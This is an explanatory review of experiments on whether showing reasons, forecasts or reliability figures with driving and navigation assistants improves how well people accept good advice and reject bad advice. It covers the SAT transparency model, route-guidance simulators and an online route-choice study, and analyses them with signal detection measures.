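# How showing more information about a driving or navigation assistant changes whether people follow it: the experiments

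## What is shown, what is measured and what counts as good reliance

Driving and navigation assistants recommend routes, speeds or manoeuvres to a driver, or drive the car for part of a journey and then hand it back. Some show only the recommendation, as a line on a map or an arrow. Others add the reason for it, a forecast of the result or some indication of the system's confidence. Researchers call the amount of this information "transparency", and their experiments vary it and record whether people follow the assistant. Designers usually add information in the hope that people will accept good advice and reject bad advice. People may instead accept both more often, and which happens may depend on how much attention they can spare from driving.

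A detour in 2023 shows why the answer is not obvious. On 19 November a dust storm shut parts of Interstate 15, the freeway between Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and Google Maps sent some drivers round the closure on desert roads. KTLA reported that at least one of those roads led nowhere and left people stranded. One driver told the station that her group had thought it safer to avoid the storm. Google apologised and, according to KTVU's *Multiple cars stranded after Google Maps leads them 'straight into the desert'* (2023), said it would stop routing drivers down those roads.

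A screen could propose such a detour in two ways. One version shows only "Leave at the next exit", and the other adds "Dust storm: freeway closed ahead". The added statement is true and is a good reason to leave the freeway, but it is no evidence about the dirt road beyond the exit. A driver who thinks about it may notice this and look at the map again, while a driver in heavy traffic may take the statement as a reason to trust the whole route.

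### The SAT model

Many experimenters sort the information on such a screen with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, for soldiers who supervise robots and planning software. They took its three-way division from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

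Level 1 is information about the assistant's current state, goal and intended action. A navigation app that draws the proposed route and announces the next turn gives level 1 information, and so does an automated car that displays "Changing to the left lane".

Level 2 covers the assistant's reasoning, which includes why it chose an action and which constraints it took into account. Examples are "Freeway closed ahead" and "Slow lorry in this lane".

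Level 3 is the projected outcome and its uncertainty. Examples are "Arrival 18:40, with a 60 per cent chance that the road is passable", or a warning from an automated car that it may lose the lane markings within the next kilometre.

Unlike Endsley's levels, those of the SAT model need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning in between. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. The 2014 report lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes how some later experiments tested uncertainty separately from the other projections. Two studies that both claim a "level 3" display may therefore have shown people rather different information,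 so it helps to check what was on the screen before comparing them.

A second set of levels, defined by the engineering society SAE International, grades a car's driving automation from 0 to 5. Only Levels 2 and 3 matter for these experiments. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, called conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may attend to something else, but must take over when the car requests it. A takeover is when the driver resumes control, whether on request or by choice.

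### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the assistant will perform well, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is the act of accepting a recommendation or leaving the automation in control. People often have one without the other. A driver in a strange town at night may follow an app they have a low opinion of, and a driver on the daily commute may ignore one they think highly of. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

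Researchers have been slow to act on this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results on AI-assisted decisions and found 22 papers that measured objectively whether people relied on the right advice. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people can do this. A measure called "reliance" may also be a questionnaire answer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks and reports "intended reliance", which is people's stated willingness to use the system again.

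Chen and colleagues want a high rate of acceptance when the agent is right and a high rate of refusal when it is wrong. They say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because if the added information shows that the agent is unreliable, a person who understands it should trust the agent less. Higher trust alone therefore does not show that a display has succeeded.

### Four outcomes

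That aim takes two numbers to describe. A recommendation is correct or wrong, and the driver accepts or rejects it. Write r, the assistant's reliability, for the share of its recommendations that are correct. Write h for the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and f for the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. The four possible outcomes then occur in these proportions:

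| | Driver accepts | Driver rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | r·h (good decision) | r·(1 − h) (under-reliance) |
| Advice wrong | (1 − r)·f (over-reliance) | (1 − r)·(1 − f) (good decision) |

Chen and colleagues label these cells with terms from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, hence the letters h and f. Rejecting correct advice is a miss, and rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues count not overriding an action under way as acceptance, so the scheme applies to automated cars, where f is the share of the automation's mistakes during which the driver leaves it in control. In experiments where people guided a simulated convoy with a route-planning agent, researchers recorded the acceptance of wrong routes as "complacent behaviour".

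The share of good decisions is the sum of the two good cells:

**r·h + (1 − r)·(1 − f)**

Schoeffer and colleagues arrive at the same sum in different notation. The sum holds when there are only two options, because a driver who rejects the wrong one then has to take the right one. With three routes, a driver can reject a bad recommendation and pick another bad route. Chen and colleagues give that case a fifth row in their table and call it an error. An experiment with several routes therefore has to record which route people took as well as whether they rejected the recommendation.

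Now let a new display change h by Δh and f by Δf, while the assistant behind it stays the same. The share of good decisions changes by r·Δh − (1 − r)·Δf. The display helps when

**r·Δh > (1 − r)·Δf**

For the display to help, the extra correct recommendations that people accept must outnumber the extra wrong ones. If people accept a smaller share of wrong recommendations (f falls) and no smaller share of correct ones (h does not fall), the display helps unless the assistant is perfectly reliable. If both f and h rise, the result depends on how much each rises and how reliable the assistant is.

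An invented example shows how awkward it can be to judge whether reliance is good. Display A shows only the route, and people accept 80 per cent of the correct recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Display B adds reasons, and people accept 90 per cent of the correct recommendations and 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance when correct, h | 0.80 | 0.90 |
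| Acceptance when wrong, f | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Good decisions if r = 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Good decisions if r = 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Response bias, c | −0.42 | −0.90 |

Display B looks like an improvement when the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, but it does harm when the assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, even though it affects people in the same way. The switch happens at a reliability of r = 2/3, where the gain when the assistant is right, 0.10·r, equals the loss when it is wrong, 0.20·(1 − r). The reliability an experimenter chooses for a scripted assistant therefore partly determines whether its explanations appear to help.

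The gain at r = 0.8 is also less impressive than it looks. A driver who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would decide well 80 per cent of the time, which is better than people do with either display. Display B has only moved people closer to accepting everything. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people accept more recommendations.

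Acceptance rates are no better a measure. In the example, overall acceptance rises from 74 to 86 per cent when r is 0.8 and from 68 to 82 per cent when r is 0.6, so a study that recorded only acceptance would report much the same "success" in both cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how little an acceptance rate reveals about the quality of decisions. If a system is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, all their decisions are good when they refuse exactly the wrong advice, but only a third are good when all their refusals fall on correct advice.

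Some mistakes on the road do more damage than others, but the formula weights them all equally. A driver who refuses a good detour may lose ten minutes in a queue, while one who accepts a bad detour may get stuck in the sand. If a wrong acceptance does k times the damage of a wrong refusal, the condition becomes r·Δh > k·(1 − r)·Δf. At r = 0.8, display B is then better only if k is below 2.

### Discrimination and response bias

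The share of good decisions mixes two things: how well people tell good advice from bad, and how ready they are to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory separates them. Its measure of discrimination is

**d′ = z(h) − z(f)**

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether that means accepting nearly everything or nearly nothing. The companion measure is the response bias, c = −½·[z(h) + z(f)]. A negative c means a general leaning towards acceptance, a positive c a leaning towards refusal.

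In the invented example, d′ falls slightly, from 0.84 under display A to 0.76 under display B, while c changes much more. The fall in d′ does not depend on the assistant's reliability, r. People under display B are a little worse at telling good routes from bad ones and much more willing to accept both. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for separating the two measures because an interface's design can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and figures for accuracy or agreement do not reveal that change. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the same theory to describe how people detect a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

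d′ is imprecise when each driver sees few wrong recommendations. A driver who refuses every wrong recommendation has an f of 0, for which z is infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it in a study of people sorting images into hazardous and safe. If a session contains four wrong recommendations, a driver who refuses all four gets an f of 0.125, and a driver who accepts one of them gets 0.25. That one decision changes d′ by almost half a point, several times the difference between displays A and B. An experiment with few wrong recommendations therefore needs many participants to give a useful d′.

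h also counts a driver who would have taken the recommended road anyway as accepting the recommendation, although the assistant changed nothing. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed deal with this by asking for the person's own decision before showing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used such data from medical diagnosis, deepfake detection and other desk tasks, and looked only at cases in which the person and the AI had disagreed. In those cases, people adopted correct advice 34 per cent of the time and wrong advice 20 per cent. Taken at face value, those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a strong leaning towards refusal, contrary to the idea that people simply defer to machines.

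Asking drivers for their own choice before showing the advice is seldom practical at the wheel, and people may stick to the answer they gave. In most driving tasks the advice and the decision come together, so the absolute level of h or f is weak evidence of the assistant's influence. Some drivers would have gone that way anyway. Differences between displays are better evidence if drivers were randomly assigned to them, because each group then contains about the same proportion of such drivers.

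### Three rival predictions

The hopeful prediction is that added information exposes the assistant's errors, so that f falls, h holds steady or rises, and d′ goes up. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* makes the case with an agent that lists the constraints behind its plan. An operator who knows that one of these constraints no longer matters can see that the plan is poor, and could not have seen this without the list. Similarly, if an app showed that it was avoiding a bridge because of a closure, a driver who had crossed that bridge an hour ago could spot the error. For this to work, the stated reason has to concern the flaw, the driver has to know something that the assistant does not, and the driver has to read the message and think about it. In the desert case, a message about the dust storm would not have met the first condition.

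The more pessimistic prediction is that any explanation, good or bad, makes a recommendation look well thought out, so people accept more recommendations whether or not they are correct. In that case h and f both rise, c falls and d′ stays about the same. Display B roughly fits this pattern. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several experiments outside driving in which explanations raised or lowered acceptance regardless of whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have often found explanations to cause over-reliance, but their table of interventions lists the common kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

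The remaining prediction is that the content of the information matters less than the effort of taking it in. Reading a message takes attention away from the road, the map or the camera picture, where evidence of a mistake would appear. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the level of information, because the operator has more to read and process, and suggested integrated displays as a partial remedy. If distraction matters most, d′ falls and people tend increasingly towards whichever response takes the least effort, which with a navigation app is usually to follow the route shown.

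Persuasion and distraction can therefore have very similar effects, with drivers accepting more wrong advice and getting no better at telling it from right advice. Two comparisons would help to separate them. One is between a short, empty reason, which should persuade but hardly distract, and a long, irrelevant message, which should distract without persuading. The other is between less busy and busier drivers, since the harm from distraction should grow as the driver gets busier. The hopeful prediction that a reason will expose errors also depends on attention, because a driver with none to spare cannot check the reason against anything. The same sentence could quite possibly help a driver notice an error while waiting at a red light, but help persuade that driver to take the wrong route on a busy roundabout.

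Evidence from desk tasks is inconclusive. Berger and colleagues examined 16 experimental conditions in which people received AI advice with explanations but did not have to watch a road. Across about 50,000 decisions on skin lesions, product reviews and fake hotel reviews, they found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or response bias.

### Measuring attention

Because so much depends on drivers' spare attention, it matters how experimenters estimate it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats detecting the relevant cues as necessary for noticing a fault, and lists limited attention as one of the things that impair detection. Attention cannot be observed directly, so the driving studies infer it, in different ways.

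One method is to give drivers a second task, such as answering messages or doing sums aloud. The experimenter decides who gets it, so if busy drivers accept more wrong advice than idle ones, the load is the likely cause. This makes it the best method for testing whether a display's effect depends on spare attention, though it doesn't show where a driver's remaining attention went. Some drivers protect themselves by neglecting the second task, so careful experimenters score that task too.

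Eye-tracking partly fills this gap by recording whether a driver looked at the message, the mirror or the obstacle, for how long, and whether before or after deciding. It cannot show that the driver noticed what was there, because people can look straight at something and miss it. Cause and effect are also harder to separate than when experimenters impose a task. If drivers who look longer at the map reject more wrong routes, looking may have helped them, or they may have looked longer because they already suspected the route was wrong.

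The cheapest method is a questionnaire. Participants may rate how demanding the drive was afterwards, or report general habits beforehand, such as how readily they leave a machine unwatched, which researchers call complacency potential. Questionnaires work in online experiments, where there may be no eye-tracker, and can show whether a display suits some kinds of people and harms others. But these groups are based on participants' answers rather than random assignment, so driving experience or interest in the task could explain any difference between them. A driver's score on a general habit also doesn't show whether that driver was watching when the wrong route came up.

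## Route-guidance simulators: how accuracy and familiarity affect whether drivers follow advice

Researchers began testing route guidance around 1990, when hardly any cars had it. Most of the assistants they built or simulated gave a direction or a traffic report without a reason, so drivers had to judge the advice from what they knew of the roads, how accurate the assistant had been so far and what they could see ahead. These experiments show how well people judge advice without explanations, and are a baseline for later experiments that add them.

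### Accuracy and trust in a simulated Seattle

In *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings*, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz (1997) asked how accurate traffic information must be before drivers will use it. They tested 48 people aged 18 to 35, all used to driving in Seattle, on a simulator at the research organisation Battelle. The fullest account of the experiment is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998).

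Each driver sat in front of two screens. One played video of the road ahead, and the other showed a map. Touching a stretch of road on the map brought up a report of light or heavy traffic there. Each trip consisted of seven stretches, with 33 possible routes. Drivers had to request a report on each stretch before entering it, but they could ignore what it said. They started every trip with a possible bonus of $15. Choosing a slower stretch reduced the bonus by between 5 cents and $2.14, and running into heavy traffic halved what remained.

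Each driver made two trips in Seattle and two in "New City", which the researchers assembled from video of other roads in the region. Both networks had the same layout, but the New City map was rotated by 90 degrees. All the reports were correct on the first two trips. On the last two, some drivers got false reports on two of the seven stretches (71 per cent accuracy) and the others got them on four (43 per cent).

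Drivers lost more money when the reports were inaccurate, but this is weak evidence of whether they followed them. Anyone who believes a false report of light traffic drives into a queue and loses money, even if drivers are as willing as before to use the assistant. The number of requests is better evidence. Drivers asked for 27.3 reports per trip when the information was accurate and 34.8 when it was not, so they kept consulting the assistant after it had misled them. In an earlier Battelle experiment that charged 10 cents a request, drivers spent as much on reports that were 77 per cent accurate as on perfect ones, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Reaction To Unreliable Traffic Information* (1995).

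After each stretch, drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100. Trust fell after a false report and recovered after correct ones, though less fully in the 43 per cent group. It differed little by whether the error had hurt them. Trust averaged 68.8 when heavy traffic had been reported as light and 71.3 when light traffic had been reported as heavy, and the difference was not statistically significant.

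The Federal Highway Administration concluded that drivers find 71 per cent accuracy acceptable, and advised designers to stay above it. But the experiment tested nothing between 43 and 71 per cent, so it doesn't show that 71 per cent is the minimum drivers will accept. Every driver had also made two trips with perfect information before meeting an error, which may have made them more patient. They might be less forgiving of an app that gave two false reports on the first trip. The drivers who received 43 per cent accuracy were right to lose trust, because the only possible answers were "light" and "heavy", and a coin toss would have been correct more often.

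### Drivers who know the area

Even with accurate reports, drivers lost more money in Seattle, the city they knew, than in New City (an average of $10.34 against $8.67). They didn't ask for less information in Seattle, and they trusted the assistant about equally in both places, but they were more confident in their own judgement in Seattle (76.6) than in New City (71.7). The researchers suggest that people who know an area combine a traffic report with their own idea of where the queues will be and give the report too little weight, which is under-reliance (a lower h) without any loss of trust.

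The result fits a rule that Kantowitz and his co-authors took from studies of people running industrial processes. Operators tend to leave the automation in control when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take over when they don't. When the reports in Seattle were inaccurate, drivers' average self-confidence was higher than their average trust. The researchers warn that differences between two such ratings are erratic, and that people may trust an assistant because they have decided to use it.

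They also state that false information did more harm in Seattle, the familiar city, but the penalties don't show this. Penalties rose less steeply in Seattle than in New City, probably because drivers in Seattle were already losing close to the maximum of about $13.

"Familiarity" can mean knowing a place beforehand or having driven the same simulated roads several times, and earlier experiments had found conflicting effects. In a simulator with photographs of a Californian freeway corridor, people who knew the area chose much the same routes as people who didn't, though the experimenters suspected that nobody in their sample knew it well. In the Battelle study, repetition alone did not reduce trust, and average losses fell from $9.80 on the first trip to $9.20 on the second. Users of a British simulator, IGOR, became less willing to accept advice as they learned the roads.

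### Good and bad advice in IGOR

IGOR (Interactive Guidance on Routes) was a simulator that ran on a portable computer and reduced driving to a series of choices at junctions. The screen showed each junction from above, with any queues on the exits and an arrow for the recommended exit (Bonsall, 1992, *Research Methods for the Study of Driver Response*). The recommended exit was usually on the quickest route, but the researchers sometimes made the advice worse without telling the users. By January 1992 more than 700 people in Britain, France, Greece and the Netherlands had taken part.

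The Leeds researchers graded advice by how bad it was instead of marking it right or wrong. One measure, which the Federal Highway Administration describes, is the shortest journey time on the recommended route divided by the shortest time on any route. Perfect advice scores 1, and advice that leads to a 12-minute journey when 10 minutes was possible scores 1.2.

Bonsall and Joint (1991), in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, report that acceptance was closely correlated with the quality of the advice, so people could to some extent tell good advice from bad without any explanation. Part of the correlation may come from people who would have chosen the good exit anyway, which is why the IGOR simulator also recorded journeys without guidance. People also looked for corroboration, and were more willing to accept advice to take an exit if it pointed towards the destination, had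 no queue or was the one other drivers were taking.

Those clues are sensible but can mislead. A good detour often starts by leading away from the destination, and a clear exit may lead to a jam two junctions later. An explanation could help most when the advice is good but looks wrong to the driver.

Whether people accepted advice in IGOR also depended on how reliable earlier advice had been. This makes the effect of repetition hard to interpret, because people were learning an invented road network and an unfamiliar assistant at the same time. Someone who refuses more advice on the fifth journey may know the roads better or may have noticed the assistant's mistakes.

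### Commuters in Berlin

The same group surveyed drivers in the Berlin trial of LISB, an in-car system that gave directions based on current traffic. The drivers remained committed to the trial but used the equipment less over time. Bonsall and Joint found that drivers often disregarded advice on regular journeys because they thought the routes were poor, and valued it much more when looking for a new destination. In *Using Travel Simulation to Investigate Driver Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Systems*, Firmin and Budhiraja (2005) put the share of users who "almost always" followed the guidance at about 23 per cent on familiar journeys and about 62 per cent in unfamiliar areas.

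They also cite a finding that 76 per cent of respondents preferred guidance to traffic information in unfamiliar areas, but only 13 per cent did in familiar ones. People who know the roads apparently want to hear about the traffic and choose a route themselves. For them, a traffic report may be more useful than an instruction, whether or not it makes them follow the instruction more often.

These questionnaire answers cannot show whether the routes that commuters disliked were actually slower. People also don't always drive as they say they would. In a simulator study of roadside message signs, Ardeshiri, Jeihani and Peeta (2015) found that individuals' route choices could differ significantly from their questionnaire answers.

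### Following advice and agreeing with it

Firmin and Budhiraja's own experiment shows that stated and actual behaviour can differ widely. About 30 staff and students at the University of Leeds drove through an invented town on TRAVSIM, a later simulator with a simple view through the windscreen. After a practice journey, they made four more between the same two points. The researchers gave them better paper maps over successive journeys, but on the last one switched to poorer guidance without improving the map.

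| Journey | Paper map | Guidance | Said they used the guidance rather than the map | Followed the guided route throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Main roads only | Best route | 56% | 40% |
| 3 | All roads | Best route | 20% | 37% |
| 4 | All roads and risk of delay | Best route | 16% | 53% |
| 5 | All roads and risk of delay | Poorer route | 32% | 17% |

Between journeys 2 and 4, far fewer people said they were using the guidance, yet somewhat more drove the whole recommended route. Firmin and Budhiraja explain that people with a good map found the best route themselves, and it happened to be the one the assistant recommended. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reliance had grown, depending on whether they looked only at the routes or only at the answers.

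Gotts and Bonsall (1993), in *Drivers' Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Information Systems*, found a similar effect on real roads. Eighteen drivers made three trips through parts of Leeds they hardly knew. On one trip, a speech synthesiser told them where to turn, while an experimenter in the back seat secretly operated it. Drivers kept closer to the recommended routes when they had guidance, but also when they had made the trip once before.

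On TRAVSIM's last journey, 77 per cent of people initially followed the poorer route, but only 17 per cent followed it to the end. The acceptance of wrong advice, f, therefore depends heavily on whether one counts the first decision or the whole journey. Most people noticed something wrong and left the route, but the experiment cannot show how much the map helped them notice, because nobody received poor guidance while they had a poor map.

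### Telling drivers how reliable the assistant is

If drivers judge an assistant by its record, a designer could tell them that record. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, tried this with 41 students in a driving simulator. The students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to hospital, with a $50 prize for the best performance. They spent 12 minutes learning the route from maps and pictures, then drove it twice with a spoken navigation aid, which the experimenters described as 75 per cent reliable before one run and 95 per cent reliable before the other, in varying order.

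The stated figure had no significant effect on speed, distance, time or success. Average journey times for the two figures differed by 27 seconds in a drive of over eight minutes. Practice mattered much more, with fifteen people running out of time on their first run and six on their second, whichever figure they had heard.

There is a good reason why the figure might change little. Suppose a driver knows only the aid's reliability, r, and that a wrong acceptance is again k times as costly as a wrong refusal. Following an instruction is then worthwhile if

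**r > k·(1 − r)**

At r = 0.75 this holds when k is below 3, and at r = 0.95 when k is below 19. If both mistakes are about equally bad, the driver should follow every instruction at either accuracy. Telling people "95 per cent" instead of "75 per cent" should matter only when a wrong turn is much worse than ignoring good advice. The figure also doesn't show which instructions are wrong, so by itself it can make people accept more or fewer instructions overall, but it can't help them tell right instructions from wrong ones.

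The students had learned the route, and the fourth instruction contradicted it, although the alternative route would still have taken them to the destination. Kennedy and colleagues add that the directions were only occasionally correct for the rest of the first run. By the second run, the students could compare the aid's stated reliability with their own experience of it, and the researchers think they soon ignored the aid and drove from memory.

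The null result rules out a large effect on driving performance but not a modest one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in journey time runs from about one minute in one direction to nearly two minutes in the other. By a standard calculation, a comparison of this kind with 41 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, and would often fail to detect a smaller one. More importantly, the researchers predicted a change in compliance but did not report any measure of it. Two drivers with the same journey time may have followed very different numbers of instructions, so the experiment gives no value for h or f.

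In an earlier experiment by Kennedy and Bliss, a navigation aid gave drivers five correct directions and then told them to make an illegal left turn at a clearly signed junction. Nearly 80 per cent turned, and 73 per cent of those who did gave the instruction as their reason. The aid had offered no explanation, so high acceptance of a wrong route in an experiment with explanations does not by itself show that the explanations caused it.

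### Navigation apps on everyday journeys

In the simulators, the experimenters decided what counted as a good route and often paid people to find it, but drivers on their own journeys have other aims. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, by 17 people who already used navigation apps or in-car systems. They filmed the road and the navigation screen, then showed the drivers clips of where they had left the recommended route and asked why.

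Drivers set out on the recommended route in 15 of 31 commutes and 22 of 34 occasional trips. The difference is in the same direction as in Berlin, but it is small for so few people. Once under way, drivers left the recommended route about twice per trip on commutes and slightly more often on other journeys. Some of these departures were missed turns or searches for a parking space rather than refusals.

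Familiarity was a factor in route choice on 86 per cent of trips, and a fast arrival time on only 18 per cent. One driver said he would try a new route to save at least ten minutes, but not to save two to five. Others avoided narrow or badly lit roads, or refused to pay a toll when the free road was clear. Some kept the app on for traffic news while driving their usual route.

Trips on which drivers left the recommended route at least once took an average of three minutes longer than the estimate for that route, but individual trips varied so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any single decision. A driver who accepts three extra minutes to take a wide, well-lit road also may not have made a mistake. Counting every refusal of the fastest route as under-reliance assumes that all drivers want the fastest route.

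One driver rejected a detour even though the app marked part of his usual road red for heavy traffic. The detour was almost twice as long as his usual route. He took the usual route, found it clear and arrived in about 15 minutes. The detour was estimated to take 19. Samson and Sumi suspect that the app had misclassified a long wait at a traffic light as congestion. The driver had used the road for years and could judge the warning from experience, whereas a visitor would have had little reason to doubt it.

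## The online route-choice experiment: reasons that led people to accept wrong routes

Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024), in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, expected people to catch more of an assistant's mistakes if they could see the reasons for its advice. They took their task from experiments in which people guided a simulated military convoy with a route-planning agent, and simplified it so that anyone could do it at home on a computer. Contrary to their prediction, people who saw reasons accepted more wrong routes than people who saw none.

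### Nineteen maps

The researchers recruited 146 unpaid participants through social media and mailing lists, 104 of whom finished. The researchers excluded three who had taken part in a similar study and 11 who had been too quick or too slow. The remaining 90 were aged 18 to 65, with an average age of 34, and 92 per cent had a driving licence. The session took about 14 minutes on average.

Each person worked through 19 maps in a fixed order, trying to choose the fastest route from a starting point to a destination. A solid line showed the original route and a dashed line showed an alternative. The "AI" was a script that always recommended the alternative. Warning labels marked disruptions that would cause delays. On 15 maps the disruption was on the original route, so the alternative was faster and the recommendation was correct. On the other four the original route was clear, and the recommendation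 was wrong. The assistant's reliability, r, was therefore 15/19, or 79 per cent.

To catch a wrong recommendation, a participant had to find the warning label and check whether the solid line ran through it. In the researchers' example, the label is on neither route. The original route is open and shorter, so switching only makes the journey longer. Participants could see this without knowing the area or remembering anything, because the routes, the label and the recommendation were all in front of them.

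Half the participants, assigned at random, also saw a reason for each recommendation. The reason consisted of the type of disruption, such as an accident, snowfall or a road closure, and the purpose of the change, such as avoiding a traffic jam. This is level 2 information in the SAT model. The other half saw only the map, its labels and the recommendation.

Participants knew from the instructions that the AI was not perfect. They had no second task and no time limit, but the researchers asked them to decide as quickly as they could. They never found out whether a choice had been right, so they could not learn how often the assistant was right, as users of the IGOR simulator had. They could judge each recommendation only by looking at the map.

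### Worse than accepting everything

Across both groups, people accepted 80.1 per cent of the correct recommendations and 46.1 per cent of the wrong ones. The average participant therefore accepted about 12.0 of the 15 correct recommendations and rejected about 2.2 of the four wrong ones, making the right decision on 14.2 of the 19 maps, or 75 per cent. Accepting every recommendation would have been right on 15 maps, or 79 per cent.

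The group given reasons contributed more to this poor result. In Harbarth and colleagues' plot of acceptance rates, people with reasons accepted about 25 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations and about 5 points fewer of the correct ones than people without reasons. Combining these differences with the overall averages, and assuming groups of equal size, gives the following approximate figures.

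| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance when correct, h | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Acceptance when wrong, f | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Good decisions | 79% | 70% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Response bias, c | −0.3 | −0.5 |

People who saw no reasons did about as well as they would have done by accepting every recommendation, while people who saw reasons did about nine points worse. Somewhat more than half of that loss came from accepting wrong routes, and the rest came from refusing correct ones. Because 15 of the 19 recommendations were correct, even a small drop in how often people accepted correct routes mattered.

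The gap between h and f was much narrower in the group with reasons, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The d′ values in the table are only a rough guide because they come from group averages, not individual participants, but d′ falls by more than half. People given reasons were slightly more inclined to accept recommendations, but mainly they were worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

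A typical participant who was shown reasons accepted one more wrong recommendation and 0.75 fewer correct ones than a participant who wasn't. These changes nearly cancel out, raising total acceptance over the 19 maps by only about one percentage point, so researchers who recorded only overall acceptance would have concluded that the reasons made no difference.

### What people said about themselves

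After the maps, participants filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to hand work over to AI when busy and to leave an AI unwatched. People who had seen reasons had relied more on wrong advice, yet they said they were less willing to hand over work, averaging 3.74 on a five-point scale against 4.09 for the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to leave an AI unwatched.

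The drop in stated willingness is weaker evidence than the choices on the maps. It is statistically significant alone (p = 0.028), but a test of both parts of the questionnaire together is not (p = 0.089). Neither part correlated with how many wrong routes a person had accepted. About 88 per cent of participants denied having trusted the AI blindly. They may have been right, since someone can look at a map, misread it and accept a wrong route. But the answers would not have helped a designer find out which display led to mistakes.

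The researchers also measured "performance expectancy", which is how useful a person thinks the AI is for the task. People who rated the AI as more useful were more willing to hand work over to it, but across the whole sample they did not accept more wrong routes. Higher ratings were linked to accepting more wrong routes only among people who saw reasons. This link differed significantly between people who saw reasons and those who didn't (p = 0.003), again in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

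Harbarth and colleagues suggest that people who were given no reasons had to study the map, so their opinion of the AI mattered little, while easily understood reasons gave the others a false sense of security. But participants rated the AI only after they had finished the maps, so the reasons may have produced the good opinions. Someone who found the reasons convincing could have followed more of the advice, never learned that some of it was wrong, and then rated the AI as useful. In that case, the experiment would be weak evidence about people who start out with a good opinion of the AI.

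### Weak points in the evidence

Some of the article's printed statistics cannot be right. For the overall effect of reasons on acceptance, it reports F = 0.50, p = 0.002 and an effect size of 0.11. The p value is calculated from F, and with 90 people an F of 0.50 would give a p value of about 0.48 and an effect size below 0.01. An F of 10.50 would fit both of the other numbers, so the printed value is probably missing its first digit. The test of willingness to hand over work is also inconsistent, since F = 2.72 would give a p value of about 0.10, not the reported 0.031.

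These look like typing errors, and the main finding does not depend on them. The researchers also compared the two groups with a test that uses only the rank order of participants. The median participant accepted one of the four wrong recommendations when no reasons were given and two when they were, and the difference was again significant (p < 0.001). This second test also matters because, as the researchers acknowledge, a score with only five possible values does not meet the first test's assumptions.

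A more serious weakness is that the experiment included only four wrong recommendations, and everyone saw them in the same order. With about 45 people in each group, it measures quite precisely how people responded to those four maps, but it gives much weaker evidence about other maps. The 25-point difference amounts to one extra mistake per person. Two maps with especially misleading reasons could account for all of it if acceptance rose by 50 points on each.

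Nearly three in ten of the people recruited did not finish. If one version of the task led more people to quit than the other, the groups that finished may not have been comparable. Participants also rejected a fifth of the correct recommendations, although the disruption was plainly marked on the original route. Some may have misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Real drivers have more reason to look carefully, because they would have to sit in the traffic jam themselves. Harbarth and colleagues warn against applying their results to aviation or automated driving, where mistakes have worse consequences and people have other tasks to manage.

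### Why reasons helped in the convoy

The convoy experiments on which the online task was modelled had suggested that reasons help. In the first, *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that people accepted 54 per cent of the agent's wrong recommendations without reasons and 19 per cent with them. In the online experiment, people accepted roughly 34 per cent without reasons and 59 per cent with them. In both experiments, people saw a map with a marked hazard, an original route and a detour, and the reasons explained why the assistant recommended leaving the original route.

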